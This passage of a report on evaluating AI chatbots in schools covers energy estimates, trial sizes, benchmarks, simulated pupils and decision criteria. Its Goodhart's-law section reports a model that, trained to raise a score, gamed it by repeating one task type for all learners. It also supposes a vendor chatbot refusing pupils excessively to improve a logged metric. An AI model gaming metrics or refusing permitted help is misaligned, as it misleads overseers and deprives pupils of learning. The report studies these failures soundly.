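The last two might be hard to enforce against a bankrupt company, so it would be safer to export the materials every term and let the company hold as little data as possible. The school's trial already tests how lessons would work without the chatbot, because it switches the chatbot off for three weeks before the exam. If teachers can't run maths lessons properly in those weeks, the school depends on the chatbot too much, whatever the exam results.

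### The electricity and water behind a school's chatbot

A school can estimate the chatbot's electricity use by multiplying the number of pupils, the messages each pupil sends per day, the number of days and the energy per message. If all 900 pupils sent ten messages on each of 190 school days, which is heavy use for one subject, they would send 1.71 million messages a year.

The energy used per message is uncertain. In August 2025, Google published one of the few measurements from a company that runs the models. The median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), enough to run a 10-watt bulb for about a minute and a half, and 0.26 millilitres of water. The electricity figure covers cooling and idle machines but not training the model. An AI tutor may use more because its software usually sends its instructions and the conversation so far with each message, and because some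 models write out long reasoning before they answer. *How Hungry is AI?* (Jegham et al., 2025) estimated that the most demanding of these reasoning models use around 30 Wh on a long prompt.

For comparison, British building engineers use a benchmark of 40 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity per square metre a year for schools. At that rate, the school, with 7,000 square metres of floor, would use 280,000 kWh a year.

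| Energy per message | Chatbot's use in a year | Share of the school's electricity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 Wh (Google's median) | 410 kWh | 0.15% |
| 3 Wh (assumed, for long instructions and some reasoning) | 5,130 kWh | 1.8% |
| 30 Wh (the most demanding models on long prompts) | 51,300 kWh | 18% |

The lowest figure is the most plausible for short hints about equations, but the figures vary a hundredfold, so a school can't know its footprint unless the supplier discloses the energy used per message. Most of the other questions in the Commission's guidelines are harder to turn into a request for a number.

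If the lowest figure is about right, the footprint per pupil looks trivial. Each pupil's messages would use less than half a kilowatt-hour of electricity and half a litre of water a year. A 30-watt laptop used for half an hour each school day would use about six times as much electricity. The same engineers' benchmark for heating is 150 kWh per square metre, so a head teacher could save about 25 times what the chatbot uses by cutting the school's heating by 1%.

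Environmental critics reply that small amounts add up and that the figure leaves out training. Both points are true, and both can be roughly checked. If all of the world's 1.5 billion or so pupils used a chatbot as heavily as this school's pupils do, their messages would use about 0.7 terawatt-hours a year at 0.24 Wh each. That is less than 0.2% of the 415 or so terawatt-hours that the International Energy Agency estimated data centres used in 2024. At 3 Wh a message, the share would be about 2%.

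Training GPT-4 took around 50 gigawatt-hours, according to outside estimates. Spread over a billion messages a day for a year, that adds about 0.14 Wh to each message, increasing its energy use by more than half. Newer models may have taken more energy to train, and a model that few people use spreads its training energy over fewer messages.

The critics' reply is therefore weak against short text tutoring but stronger against other uses. Companies now build AI into search engines and word processors, where it runs whether or not pupils want it, and video takes far more energy than text. The Open University suggests showing a class one ready-made image instead of having each student generate one, which would cut the number of images for a class of 30 by 97%. It also points out that many of the environmental harms fall disproportionately on the Global South. A per-pupil average leaves out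 this difference, because half a litre of water matters more where a data centre draws on a scarce supply.

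## Turning a criterion into a test

A school can estimate a chatbot's electricity use without a trial, but to find out whether pupils learn from it, somebody has to try it with pupils and compare them with others. Before the school spends a term on that, it should check whether somebody else has already done it.

### What a buyer can borrow

EdReports, an American reviewer of teaching materials, examined the public claims of ten companies, from large publishers to digital-only firms, in *AI in K-12 Instructional Materials* (2026). One cited third-party evidence of its AI tool's effect on pupils' results. Two named an independent evaluator of the AI feature, one for a certificate on bias and transparency and the other for a rating of learning quality. Nearly all used some version of "trusted by teachers", but almost none explained how they had measured that trust.

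More often, the companies cited research on an older product from before they added AI. That research may be excellent, but it is evidence about a different product. Ten companies is also a small sample, and EdReports read only public material, so a supplier may have better unpublished evidence, which the school should ask for. Benner, Hensley and Garg (2026), in *Guidelines for the Safe and Responsible Use of AI in Ed Tech*, tell developers to have accuracy figures ready for schools before a contract is signed, and to publish results even when a product made no difference. Schools shouldn't expect much yet. *Opening the Book*, from the Center for Democracy and Technology, scored more than 100 education companies on how openly they describe their AI, and the average was 4 out of 16.

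Academic research is the other source, and the best guide to it is the Stanford review of November 2026. Walker and colleagues started from a repository of 1,686 papers, 868 of them added since their previous review. Of these, 201 were randomised trials or quasi-experiments. A language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, screened 185 of the 201 against American federal standards for education research and passed 81. The team read those 81 and the 16 that the model had not screened, and kept 32. With 20 from the earlier review, that makes 52 papers with strong causal evidence.

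The team acknowledges weaknesses in its method. Most of the papers are preprints, the search may have missed journal articles, and the language model may have excluded good studies before any person saw them. Only five of the 28 new studies of student tools took place in American schools.

The sample sizes are a bigger worry. According to the review's summaries, 14 of the 52 studies had fewer than 100 learners, and one had 20. With ten people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is at least about 1.3 SD, far larger than any effect a school should hope for. Finding no difference in such a small study is therefore weak evidence that the system has no effect.

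The school that has been offered the maths chatbot can take some general lessons from existing studies, such as being wary of a chatbot that hands over answers, but it almost certainly won't find results for that product.

### The school's plan

Government Technology's list of questions for school leaders to ask about a new tool rightly starts with what outcome the tool should improve and what evidence shows that it does. A test plan answers both questions and also specifies the comparison group, what result counts as failure, and what the school will do if the tool fails.

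| Criterion | Outcome | Indicator | Comparison | What counts as failure | Decision if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learners (chatbot) | Pupils solve unfamiliar equations alone | Marks on a closed-book paper, three weeks after the chatbot goes off | Classmates who, by lot, had no login | A gain below 0.1 SD | Don't renew |
| Teachers (planning assistant) | Less routine preparation, with lessons no duller | Time diaries that include checking; pupils' ratings of lessons | The same teachers in weeks without it, chosen by lot | Less than 30 minutes a week saved, or a clear fall in ratings | Cancel, or keep it only for tasks where it saved time |
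| Equity (chatbot) | The pupils furthest behind gain too | The same paper, for the lowest third on last year's marks | The lowest third without logins | No gain for them | Spend the money on staff-led practice for them |
| Sustainability (both) | The school can afford to stay and afford to leave | Full cost, including staff hours; three weeks of lessons without the tools | The sum the governors set beforehand | Cost above that sum, or lessons that fall apart | Renegotiate or leave |

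The school set the threshold in the first row at 0.1 SD because Khan Academy's free practice seems to add about 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year without any AI, and a chatbot that costs money ought to do better. Someone else could defend 0.05 or 0.2, as long as they fixed the number in advance.

For the comparison to be fair, the teachers who mark the paper shouldn't know which pupils had a login. The school also has to compare everyone who got a login, including pupils who never opened the chatbot, with everyone who didn't get one. If it drops the non-users, it compares its keener pupils with a whole year group and credits the chatbot with the effect of their keenness.

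The equity row depends on which definition of fairness the school chooses. This school gives priority to the pupils who are furthest behind. A school that cared about the gap between stronger and weaker pupils would compare the gains of the top and bottom thirds, and could reach the opposite verdict from the same marks.

The test in the teachers' row alternates weeks with and without the assistant because there are only six maths teachers. Suppose each teacher spends six weeks of a twelve-week term in each condition, and preparation time varies by about an hour from week to week. The margin of error on the time saved is then about 28 minutes a week, which is precise enough to test a promise that the assistant saves "hours". But a teacher may reuse a worksheet from an AI week in a week without AI, which would make the assistant look less useful than it is.

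### How many pupils a trial needs

To find the number of pupils for a trial, researchers decide how small an effect they want to detect and how often they are willing to be wrong. By convention, they accept a 5% chance of announcing an effect that doesn't exist and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does. Those two choices supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the formula, and $d$ is the effect in SD:

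$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.1^2} \approx 1{,}570 \text{ pupils in each group}$$

Halving the effect quadruples the number of pupils, which is why small effects cost so much to find.

The formula treats pupils' results as independent, so a trial that assigns whole classes needs more pupils than this. The intraclass correlation, written $\rho$, is the share of all the variation in marks that lies between classes. A value of 0.15 means that 15% of the variation comes from which class a pupil is in. With $m$ pupils in a class, the number needed grows by a factor called the design effect:

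$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 24 \times 0.15 = 4.6$$

So with classes of 25, the trial needs 1,570 × 4.6, or about 7,200, pupils in each group. That is about 290 classes with the chatbot and 290 without it.

Adjusting for last year's marks greatly reduces the number of classes a trial needs. If those marks predict 80% of the differences between classes and half of the differences between classmates, the trial needs only about 74 classes in each group, but the invented school has 30 maths classes in total. The simplest version of the calculation requires 3,140 learners, and only three of the randomised trials for which Walker and colleagues list a number of learners had at least that many.

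The school first thought of giving the chatbot to three whole classes and comparing them with the other three in the year group. That design does poorly in the calculation, even if the school adjusts for last year's marks. Randomly choosing which pupils within each class get the chatbot does much better, because it removes the differences between teachers from the comparison.

| Design, adjusting for last year's marks | Smallest effect it would probably detect | Chance that a useless chatbot appears to add 0.1 SD or more |
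|---|---|---|
| Three whole classes against three | about 0.7 SD | 28% |
| Half the pupils in each of the six classes | 0.27 SD | 15% |
| Half the pupils in all 30 classes | 0.12 SD | 1% |
| Half of one year group in each of eight such schools | 0.10 SD | under 1% |

The last column matters more to a head teacher than statistical significance does, because she has to renew or cancel and wants a rule that is seldom wrong. The two kinds of error are equally likely here, so with one year group she would also reject a chatbot with a true gain of 0.2 SD about 15% of the time. She may accept that for a purchase she can reverse next year.

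Including all five year groups looks like the best option for a single school. It needs 450 licences, which would cost $19,800 at Khanmigo's price of $44, and half the pupils go without for a term. Each year group needs its own test paper, and if the chatbot helps 12-year-olds but harms 15-year-olds, the effects would cancel out in the average. Pupils also lend each other logins. If a third of those without one borrow a friend's and benefit just as much, a true gain of 0.15 SD will look like 0.10. Drawing lots within a class can only test a chatbot that pupils use individually, such as for homework, and not lessons that a teacher has rebuilt around it.

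The test in the equity row stays weak in any design a school can run alone. With all 900 pupils in the trial, the lowest third has 150 pupils on each side and a margin of error of about 0.15 SD. With one year group, the margin is about 0.33 SD.

The school can't measure the planning assistant's effect on exam results, because it could only compare three teachers' classes with three others'. For evidence of that effect, it has to rely on the Turkish trial of a teachers' chatbot, and treat its own pupils' ratings of their lessons as a warning of possible problems.

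### What the cheaper instruments can do

A trial is a slow way to answer one question. A school can use other methods to answer different questions in an afternoon, and several of these can rule out a product before it runs a trial.

| Instrument | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | Whether pupils and teachers like a tool, and what annoys them | Whether anybody learned |
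| Usage logs | Who used it, when, and what they asked for | What they did elsewhere, or whether use caused learning |
| Expert rubric | Whether a product has the features that experts want | Whether those features help pupils |
| Benchmark | How models compare on identical tasks | How a product works in one school |
| Simulated pupils | Common faults, cheaply and in bulk | How real pupils will react |
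| Bias audit | Whether identical work gets different treatment | Whether the difference harms learning |
| Randomised trial | The effect of one version on some pupils, against one alternative | Why it worked, or whether the next version will |

According to aiEDU's *K-12 AI Research Atlas*, a survey of a random sample can estimate how common a view is, a survey of whoever responds can indicate only the direction of opinion, and interviews can show why people hold a view but not how common it is. A school can survey all its pupils, so its main problem is the ones who don't answer.

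Companies have more logs than any other kind of data. Bellwether (2025) found that most AI tools for schools are judged by easily tracked numbers such as logins, features used and hours saved. *LLM Pedagogical Behavior in AI Tutoring Interactions* (2026) separates the question of whether a new prompt or policy changes the help that students get from the question of whether the changed help improves learning. Companies can use logs to answer the first question. If the maths chatbot's maker claims that it now gives hints before answers, transcripts are enough to check this without an exam.

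A rubric lists opinions about what makes a product good. TEACH-AI, by Ding and Magerko, has ten components drawn from 126 publications, with questions that a rater answers yes or no or on a scale. Raters can answer some of them by trying the product, such as whether it was easy to use. Another question asks whether the AI fosters creativity, learning transfer and critical thinking. Answering that takes a trial, and a rater who ticks "yes" without one is guessing. Ding and Magerko describe the current version as mainly conceptual.

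Syed (2026), in *TEAS*, proposes a stricter list. A trustworthy product has to be verifiable (its content traces back to authoritative sources), stable (it gives consistent answers on core knowledge), auditable (the school can check it independently) and pedagogically sound. A product that fails any one of these criteria fails altogether. The first three suggest tests that a school could run itself. To check stability, for example, it could ask the chatbot the same question about negative numbers 20 times and count the contradictions. The fourth needs evidence about learning. Syed founded an educational AI company, and his table comparing frameworks gives his own framework full marks on every point, so the list is more useful as a source of tests than as a neutral standard.

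### Benchmarks, and who sits the exam

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, used to compare models on equal terms. Older benchmarks mostly test whether a model can solve problems, which is a different skill from teaching. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 studies of conversational AI tutors and sorts them by the strongest claim about learners that each can support.

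| Evidence that a study reaches, at least | Studies (of 88) |
|---|---|
| The quality of the teaching, as judged by people or by another AI | 76 |
| An effect on what learners do in the task or conversation | 27 |
| Measured learning by real people | 10 |
| Learning that transfers to new material or lasts | 1 |

Many of the 88 did not aim to measure learning, so the low numbers aren't a count of failures. They do show how far a typical claim about an AI tutor goes. The school's own criterion, performance on unfamiliar problems three weeks after the chatbot is turned off, is in the bottom row.

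Some benchmarks now test AI systems with people. In *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026), 2,383 students took a practice section of the GRE, an American admissions exam for graduate school. They then spent an hour with one of 13 AI tutors, with an expert human tutor, or watching unrelated videos, and took a second section without help. The AI tutors raised scores by about 6 percentage points more than the videos did. The estimated difference between AI and human tutoring was 0.6 points, well within the 4-point limit the team had set for calling them equivalent. The cheapest model, Gemma 4 31B, cost about seven cents a session.

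The most useful finding for a buyer is that teaching scores did not reliably predict learning. Expert tutors compared the models' lesson plans and practice problems, and the team counted good teaching moves in the transcripts. Some models near the bottom of those rankings still produced learning gains equivalent to a human tutor's. The team suspects that speed partly explains this, because faster replies in the maths section were associated with more messages, more correct practice and larger gains. This pattern is only a correlation, and it didn't hold in the verbal section.

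StudentBench still doesn't fully answer the school's question. The students were adults, the company behind the platform paid them, and they took the second test straight after the tutoring. The comparison group watched an unrelated video instead of spending the hour on practice problems, so part of the 6 points may come from practice rather than from the tutor. The school's comparison group will be doing ordinary homework, which is harder to outperform than an unrelated video.

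Testing tutors with people is expensive, so developers increasingly use simulated pupils, which are language models instructed to behave like a child who is stuck. A developer can run thousands of conversations overnight and try different replies on the same confused pupil. But simulated pupils have known faults, which *StudentSim* (2026) summarises: they solve too many or too few problems, make the wrong kinds of mistake, and strike teachers as too attentive, too fluent and emotionally flat. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) compared simulated students with real ones on 2,000 human tutoring dialogues, and argues that a system developed on simulated students is hard to trust until someone has checked how realistic those students are.

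Testing with simulated pupils predictably makes a tutor look better than it is. A simulated pupil may read every long hint carefully, whereas many real pupils in the Khanmigo trial typed bare answers. Simulation is good for finding out whether a chatbot gives in when a pupil begs for the solution ten times, but it is a poor way to estimate how much pupils will learn.

Bias audits can test the equity criterion with far fewer pupils than trials need. The school could repeat Tan and colleagues' essay test on the chatbot, using 50 pieces of its own pupils' work. Benner and colleagues also want developers to report accuracy separately for groups such as English learners and pupils with special needs. A system could average 95% accuracy overall but only 80% for one of these groups.

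### Testing one part of a product

A chatbot that adapts to pupils has to estimate what each pupil knows. If the estimate is wrong, the choices based on it will be wrong too, however friendly the conversation. Testers can check the estimate without waiting for an exam.

In the older method, knowledge tracing, software goes through a pupil's right and wrong answers in order and updates an estimate of her mastery of each skill. In *Problems with Large Language Models for Learner Modelling*, Hooshyar, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a small neural network for knowledge tracing with a general language model, Llama 3 8B. They used answers that thousands of pupils gave on the maths platform ASSISTments in 2009–10. After each answer, each model predicted whether the pupil would get the next question right.

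They scored the predictions by AUC, the chance that the software gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen right answer than to a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

| | Knowledge tracing | Llama 3 8B | Llama 3 8B after training on the pupils' data |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Updates in the wrong direction | 41% | 50% | 45% |
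| Time to train | 51 seconds | none | 198 hours |

An update is in the wrong direction if, for instance, the estimate of a pupil's mastery falls after she gets a question right. The untrained language model's updates were in the wrong direction half the time. The older method was also more accurate early in a pupil's record, when a mistaken estimate would send her to the wrong exercises for longest. But its updates were still in the wrong direction four times in ten, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of them as generally correct in direction.

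The comparison put the language model at a disadvantage. Llama 3 8B is small and, by the standards of December 2026, old. It also saw only question numbers and skill names, not the questions or pupils' writing, though language models are good at handling text. The study shows that fluent conversation is no evidence that a chatbot tracks a pupil, and that a cheap specialised component can beat a general model at a specialised job. It doesn't prove that current chatbots can't track a pupil. The Taipei tutor that helped beginners in Python combined the two approaches.

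Hooshyar and colleagues describe another experiment that a school could copy. Borchers and Shou took 75 real tutoring situations and removed one piece of information at a time, such as the pupil's earlier mistakes or the hints already given, to see whether three language models changed their replies. Only removing the pupil's mistakes changed the replies. A maths teacher could do the same with ten conversations in a lunch hour. If the chatbot gives the same reply to a pupil who has failed three times as to one who has just started, it should not be advertised as personalised.

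### Three ways to get a wrong answer

The most common mistake is to confuse satisfaction with learning. In a trial by Kreijkes and colleagues that Walker and colleagues summarise, 344 English pupils aged 14 and 15 studied two texts with a chatbot, by taking notes, or with both. Those who took notes, with or without the chatbot, understood and remembered more than those who only had the chatbot. Yet pupils preferred the chatbot and thought it had helped them more. By contrast, American high school pupils in a small trial by Heldreth and colleagues both enjoyed an interactive AI textbook more than an ordinary one and learned more from it. A good rating is therefore almost no evidence of how pupils will do in the exam, and the school's plan uses ratings only where interest is itself the outcome.

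A subtler mistake is to reward a proxy until people and machines find ways to raise it that have nothing to do with what it measured. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart. Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) give a clear example in *The learner who does not learn*. They asked Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to plan five activities for each of 2,000 invented learners. For each activity, the model chose from menus of options such as the difficulty of the content, the kind of task and the amount of support. The researchers scored each choice from -1 to +1 by how well it suited the learner, then averaged each learner's 25 scores into an index.

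The researchers then trained an open model to score higher. For the 30 learners with the worst original plans, the index rose from 0.05 to 0.42. Thirty-one trained educators, who didn't know which plans had changed, rated the plans out of five. Their average rating for those learners' plans fell from 4.46 to 3.03, while their ratings of eight unchanged plans stayed about the same.

The index scored each choice separately, so a model could get the highest score by finding the best option on each menu and repeating it for all five activities. The trained model did this, and it gave all 200 new learners the same type of task, repeated practice, whatever they already knew. The index was meant to measure how well teaching adapts to the learner, but the score rose while the model stopped adapting.

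The evidence has gaps. The trained model also replaced descriptions written for each learner with stock phrases, which may account for part of the fall in ratings, and no pupil followed any of the plans. The educators' ratings were also imprecise. Before the model was trained, 90% of them were 4 or 5, and the educators couldn't tell the plans that the index scored lowest from those it scored highest.

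The school could cause the same problem without training anything. Under England's standards, a product should log how often pupils let it think for them. If the school renewed the contract based on that number, the company could improve it by making the chatbot refuse so often that pupils took their questions to ChatGPT instead. The school should therefore keep at least one measure out of the company's reach, which in this plan is the closed-book paper. Teachers should write a new one each year and never show it to the supplier. Northcutt and colleagues similarly kept the final test from the tutors, and they hired former exam writers to produce new questions because models may have trained on published ones.

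The third mistake is to trust a result about a version that no longer exists. Fesler and colleagues warned in March 2026 that AI tools develop faster than researchers can evaluate them. The pupils in Bastani and colleagues' Turkish maths trial used GPT-4 in autumn 2023, and the journal article appeared in 2025. Northcutt and colleagues give this pace of change as one reason they did not follow their students for months. They note that Google's Gemini Flash went from version 3.5 to 3.8 between May and September 2026, and its score on one benchmark of computer tasks rose from 76% to 89%.

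Trials are still worth running even though AI models change. Some findings should hold for newer models because they depend on what pupils do, such as the finding that pupils learn less when a chatbot does their practice for them. A finding that one product produces a gain of 0.12 standard deviations is more likely to go out of date. A newer version may be better at algebra but also quicker to give pupils the answer, so a school can't assume that an upgrade only improves things.

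A school can check with little work whether a chatbot still behaves as it did in the trial. During the trial, the school records which model the chatbot runs on and saves 40 test messages with the replies. The messages include a wrong solution that the pupil insists is right, a plea for the answer, and a late-night remark about feeling hopeless. Whenever the company changes the model, a teacher sends the same messages again and compares the replies. If the new version gives full solutions where the old one gave hints, the trial no longer covers the product the school is paying for.

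## When the criteria conflict and who decides

The school's test plan covers learners, teachers, equity and sustainability, and a product can pass one test and fail another. Suppose the maths chatbot raises marks by 0.30 SD for the strongest third of pupils, by 0.15 SD for the middle third and not at all for the weakest third. The average gain is 0.15 SD, so the chatbot passes the learners' test, which requires 0.1 SD. But it fails the equity test, which requires a gain for the pupils furthest behind. Under the plan, the first result means the head teacher should renew the licences, but the second means spending the money on staff-led practice instead.

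### Three conflicts

The school could ease this conflict between a large average gain and a wider gap by splitting its budget. It could keep the chatbot for the 600 pupils who benefit, which would cost $26,400 at Khanmigo's price, and spend the other $13,200 on practice with a teacher for the remaining 300. At $40 an hour, that pays for 330 hours, or 11 hours a year for each of 30 groups of ten. This might satisfy someone who gives priority to the worst off, but someone who wants equal access would reject it because only the weakest pupils would have no login.

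A government can instead aim a tool at the pupils who are behind. England's education ministry hopes to help disadvantaged pupils with an AI tutoring programme. But Kenney (2026) reports in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE* that tutors want ministers to consult them first because they fear the tools will lack human oversight. Targeting narrows a gap only if the tool works for the pupils it targets, and in the school's example the pupils who were behind gained nothing.

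England's rule against showing full solutions by default protects pupils' practice, but it limits their choices and may exclude some of them. A pupil with a poor working memory could lose track of six hints spread over six messages and need to see the whole solution on one page. The Department for Education applies the rule to accessibility tools too. It wants filters adjusted for pupils with special educational needs, but it sets out no such adjustment for worked solutions. It also expects products to report pupils who accept long auto-completed answers, which some pupils with physical disabilities may do because typing is slow or painful.

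The screen reader was an easier case because reading a question aloud doesn't help a pupil with the history. A worked solution can make the maths accessible, but it also does the maths for the pupil. Teachers can approve a switch to full answers, but a teacher with 150 pupils would have many requests to judge, and each pupil would have to explain a difficulty she may prefer to keep private. Some pupils also want full answers restricted. In *Student Voice and the EdTech Product Safety Expectations*, Davies connects the rule to a "schools mode" that pupils had proposed.

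Teachers' discretion conflicts with uniform quality when a school wants every class to get the same lesson. Suppose its six maths teachers would each plan their own lesson on equations, scoring 9, 8, 7, 6, 5 and 4 out of ten. If they all taught the planning assistant's lesson unchanged, each would score 6. The average would fall from 6.5 to 6, but the class with the worst lesson would gain two points. That class's parents would have good reason to want the uniform lesson, even if the best teacher reasonably refused to teach it.

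The school could make the shared lesson a default that teachers may replace. If the three best teachers kept their own lessons and the others used the shared one, the average would rise to 7. But this only works if teachers know which group they are in, and a weak teacher may not. In the Turkish trial of a teachers' chatbot, the pupils of lower-performing teachers lost out.

Countries have settled this conflict differently. Raffaghelli and colleagues describe strong teacher autonomy in Finland and a national rollout of AI textbooks in South Korea with compulsory training for teachers. Neither is a clear model for others, because Finnish teachers have to work out for themselves what the law allows and most Korean pupils hardly used the textbooks.

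### Four ways to combine the criteria

Two invented products show how much the method of combining criteria matters. Solver gives pupils full solutions, marks homework for teachers, works in 30 languages and costs little. Coach gives hints and is adequate on every criterion. A school scores both out of ten.

| | Solver | Coach |
|---|---|---|
| Learners | 3 | 6 |
| Teachers | 9 | 6 |
| Equity | 8 | 6 |
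| Sustainability | 8 | 6 |
| Average | 7 | 6 |
| At least 5 on every criterion? | No | Yes |

The average is the simplest weighted score. A school that thinks learning matters more can give it a larger weight. Let $w$ be the weight on learners, and let the other three criteria share the rest equally. Solver then scores

$$3w + \frac{1-w}{3}(9+8+8) = 8.33 - 5.33\,w$$

and Coach always scores 6. So Solver wins unless learners get more than about 44% of the total weight. Equal weights look neutral, but under them the school would accept one point less of learning for one point more of teachers' time, and few schools would defend that in front of parents.

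The deeper problem is that a point for learning isn't inherently equal to a point for sustainability, so the choice of scale acts as a hidden weight. If the school scored the learners criterion out of 25 instead of 10 and changed nothing else, Solver's 3 would become 7.5 and Coach's 6 would become 15. Coach would then win by 33 to 32.5, although Solver won by 28 to 24 on the original scale.

A floor avoids this problem by setting a level that a product has to reach on one criterion, however well it does on the others. With a floor of 5, the school rejects Solver and the ranking reverses. Each floor can keep its own unit, so the criteria need no common scale. The school's test plan already works this way, with 0.1 SD for learning, 30 minutes a week for teachers and a sum of money for cost.

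The objection to floors is that they reject products with large benefits because of tiny shortfalls. A product that scored 4.9 for learners and 9 on everything else would lose to one that scored 5 on every criterion, and no school can measure learning that precisely. Even in the school's largest possible trial, with half the pupils in each of its 30 classes, a chatbot that truly added 0.13 SD would have a measured gain below the 0.1 SD floor about one time in four. Extra floors add to the risk. If each of four floors wrongly rejected a good product 10% of the time, independently of the others, the school would reject 34% of good products.

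The objection is a reason to set only a few floors, but not to abandon them. A floor makes sense where missing it would harm someone or defeat the purpose of buying the system, for example if pupils learned less with a chatbot than without it. A system that narrowly misses a floor could be given another term's trial instead of being cancelled.

A strict order of priority uses a lower criterion only to break ties on the one above. If learners come first, Coach wins. But a product that scored 6.1 for learners and 1 for everything else would beat Coach, which seems absurd. Bridget Phillipson put safety first in this way when she launched the English standards. AI "isn't effective unless it's safe", she said in the speech that the Department for Education published. Taken as a strict priority, this would rule out every chatbot, since a school without one always runs a little less risk from chatbots.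 Safety works better as a minimum requirement, which is how the standards treat it.

Deliberation means that the people affected give each other reasons until they agree or at least understand why they don't. This takes time. Participants in the Stanford summit of maths educators spent five and a half hours in joint sessions and three in smaller groups. Demszky and colleagues credit the quality of the teachers' reasoning partly to this time, and also to having something concrete to work on, colleagues who disagreed, some knowledge of how the tools work, and enough safety to speak openly. Even so, each teacher wrote a personal rubric, and the summit never had to combine the 211 criteria into one list, though some of them conflicted, such as personalisation and fairness.

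Agreement would be harder to reach in a staff meeting, because there is less time and the head teacher is in the room. Deliberation also can't replace the other methods, since a group still needs a way to decide after a day of talking. It is best used to decide, before anyone sees a score, where the floors should be and which product to prefer among those that pass.

### Who sets the floors

It makes sense for ministries to set minimum safety standards, because a chatbot that encourages self-harm is unacceptable in every school and few schools can test for it. England's Department for Education plans to run its own certification scheme for education technology and may make participation a legal requirement if too few companies join (Lucas, 2026, *Ed tech certification scheme*). The certificate would show whether a product meets safety requirements but not whether pupils learn anything from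 it, so a head teacher would be wrong to treat it as a mark of quality.

A certificate's reliability also depends on the checks behind it. In written evidence to Parliament, the EDDS Institute argued that existing certification schemes rely heavily on companies' own documents, with little independent verification of how systems behave. A state-run scheme will have the same weakness unless its assessors test the products.

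Suppliers shouldn't set the floors, because they would profit from low ones, although they know their products best and a floor that no company can meet achieves little. In England, they had an early say. According to the timeline in the Department for Education's slides, *Generative AI in Education* (2026), officials held a ministerial roundtable with technology companies in 2024, before publishing the first version of the standards. Pupils became involved in late 2025, before the second version.

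Connected by Data, a British campaign group, ran the discussions with pupils. Davies reports in *Generative AI in Education* that more than 1,000 pupils from Year 6 to Year 13 (roughly ages 10 to 18) took part in 23 schools and other settings between 1 November and 15 December 2025. They wanted proof that tools were safe, accurate and fair before schools used them. They expected the government to provide it, but also wanted a part in the decisions.

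Davies sees a strong connection between the pupils' views and the new standards, and calls the pupils' support a mandate. His organisation ran the discussions, so he has an interest in seeing them as influential. The Department published the standards five weeks after the discussions ended, which left little time for rewriting, so pupils may have confirmed the proposals more than they shaped them. Pupils also had no vote on any product. Davies wants pupils and the government to help judge whether tools are ready for use, and to discuss whether a tool adds anything to the education that pupils and teachers value, a question that England's minimum safety requirements don't settle.

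Teachers have much of the responsibility but little of the power. The European Commission notes that developers of educational software used to check whether a technique suited its purpose, and that with general-purpose AI this task is passing to teachers. This adds to the burden on teachers, whom Raffaghelli and colleagues describe as unsupported moral gatekeepers. In Italy, for example, EU law gives schools duties beyond what they can manage locally. Raffaghelli and colleagues compare countries using documents that each researcher chose for the country they work in, and they have not validated their model, so their study describes a pattern but does not measure how common it is.

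Teachers usually don't buy the tools they use. In the United States, companies sell to school districts and administrators choose. Demszky and colleagues cite research that teachers who want a leading role in these decisions are largely shut out, and suggest that using a tool or ignoring it is one of the few ways teachers can still exercise their judgement. If nobody opens the planning assistant, a head teacher shouldn't assume that her staff need more training, because they may have tried it and decided that it is no good.

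Parents can reasonably decide some things for their own child but not for the whole class. The Commission suggests that schools ask whether families can raise concerns and "opt out when appropriate". Opting out is a real choice only if the child gets equally good homework and nobody singles her out. Parents and children may also need help to respond to the consultation on certification, and the University of Oxford's collection of examples is partly meant to provide it.

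The Commission's principle of "justified choice", under which a school decides collectively and backs its decision with facts, would rule out a head teacher signing a contract after a sales demonstration. But the Commission doesn't say what should happen when teachers, parents and pupils look at the same facts and still disagree. The principle also doesn't specify whose facts count, and often the only facts available come from the supplier.

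A workable division of decisions for the invented school would start with the ministry's safety floors, which nobody in the school could lower. The maths teachers would propose the floors for learning and working time, since they know what the pupils need and would be the ones doing the extra work. Pupils and parents would comment on these before the trial and could propose others, such as a limit on what the chatbot records. The governors would settle disagreements and publish their reasons, because they are accountable for the budget. The supplier would provide evidence and answer questions but would have no vote.

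### The option of not adopting

Critics object that these criteria assume schools will adopt AI and only have to choose how, and the frameworks give some grounds for this objection. The European Commission includes "AI has no role in education" in its list of common perceptions and misperceptions. It calls the view "not uncommon, or even unreasonable", but answers that AI already influences how people learn, work and live. This is a good reason to teach pupils about AI, but it does little to justify buying a chatbot. The list has no entry for the opposite belief, that every school needs AI, though the foreword does say that teachers and students need to know when using AI is not appropriate.

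Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate, titled its study of early adopters of AI in schools and further education "The biggest risk is doing nothing". The study cites a survey in which half of England's teachers used generative AI tools. Of those who didn't, 64% said they didn't know enough about AI to use it at work, and 35% were concerned about risks such as privacy, bias and safeguarding. Ofsted presents these figures as challenges to adoption. More training could fix the lack of knowledge, but a well-founded worry about safeguarding is a reason not to use AI, and teachers don't need to overcome it.

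The way governments choose what to test can build in the same assumption. In 2025 the Department for Education's *Expression of Interest* invited companies to put forward their own tools for a trial programme in schools in England. A programme that starts from products can identify the best of them, but it will show whether the money would do more good elsewhere only if somebody adds that comparison.

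Refusing AI is still possible in practice. Raffaghelli and colleagues insist that adoption is not "a foregone conclusion", and Los Angeles paused pupils' use of generative AI in September 2026. Two months later, Tes' *AI chatbots should not be used in schools, says minister* (2026) reported that Paul Waugh had said this after a Conservative question about the "Wild West of AI chatbots". His government plans AI tutoring, so he presumably meant general-purpose chatbots.

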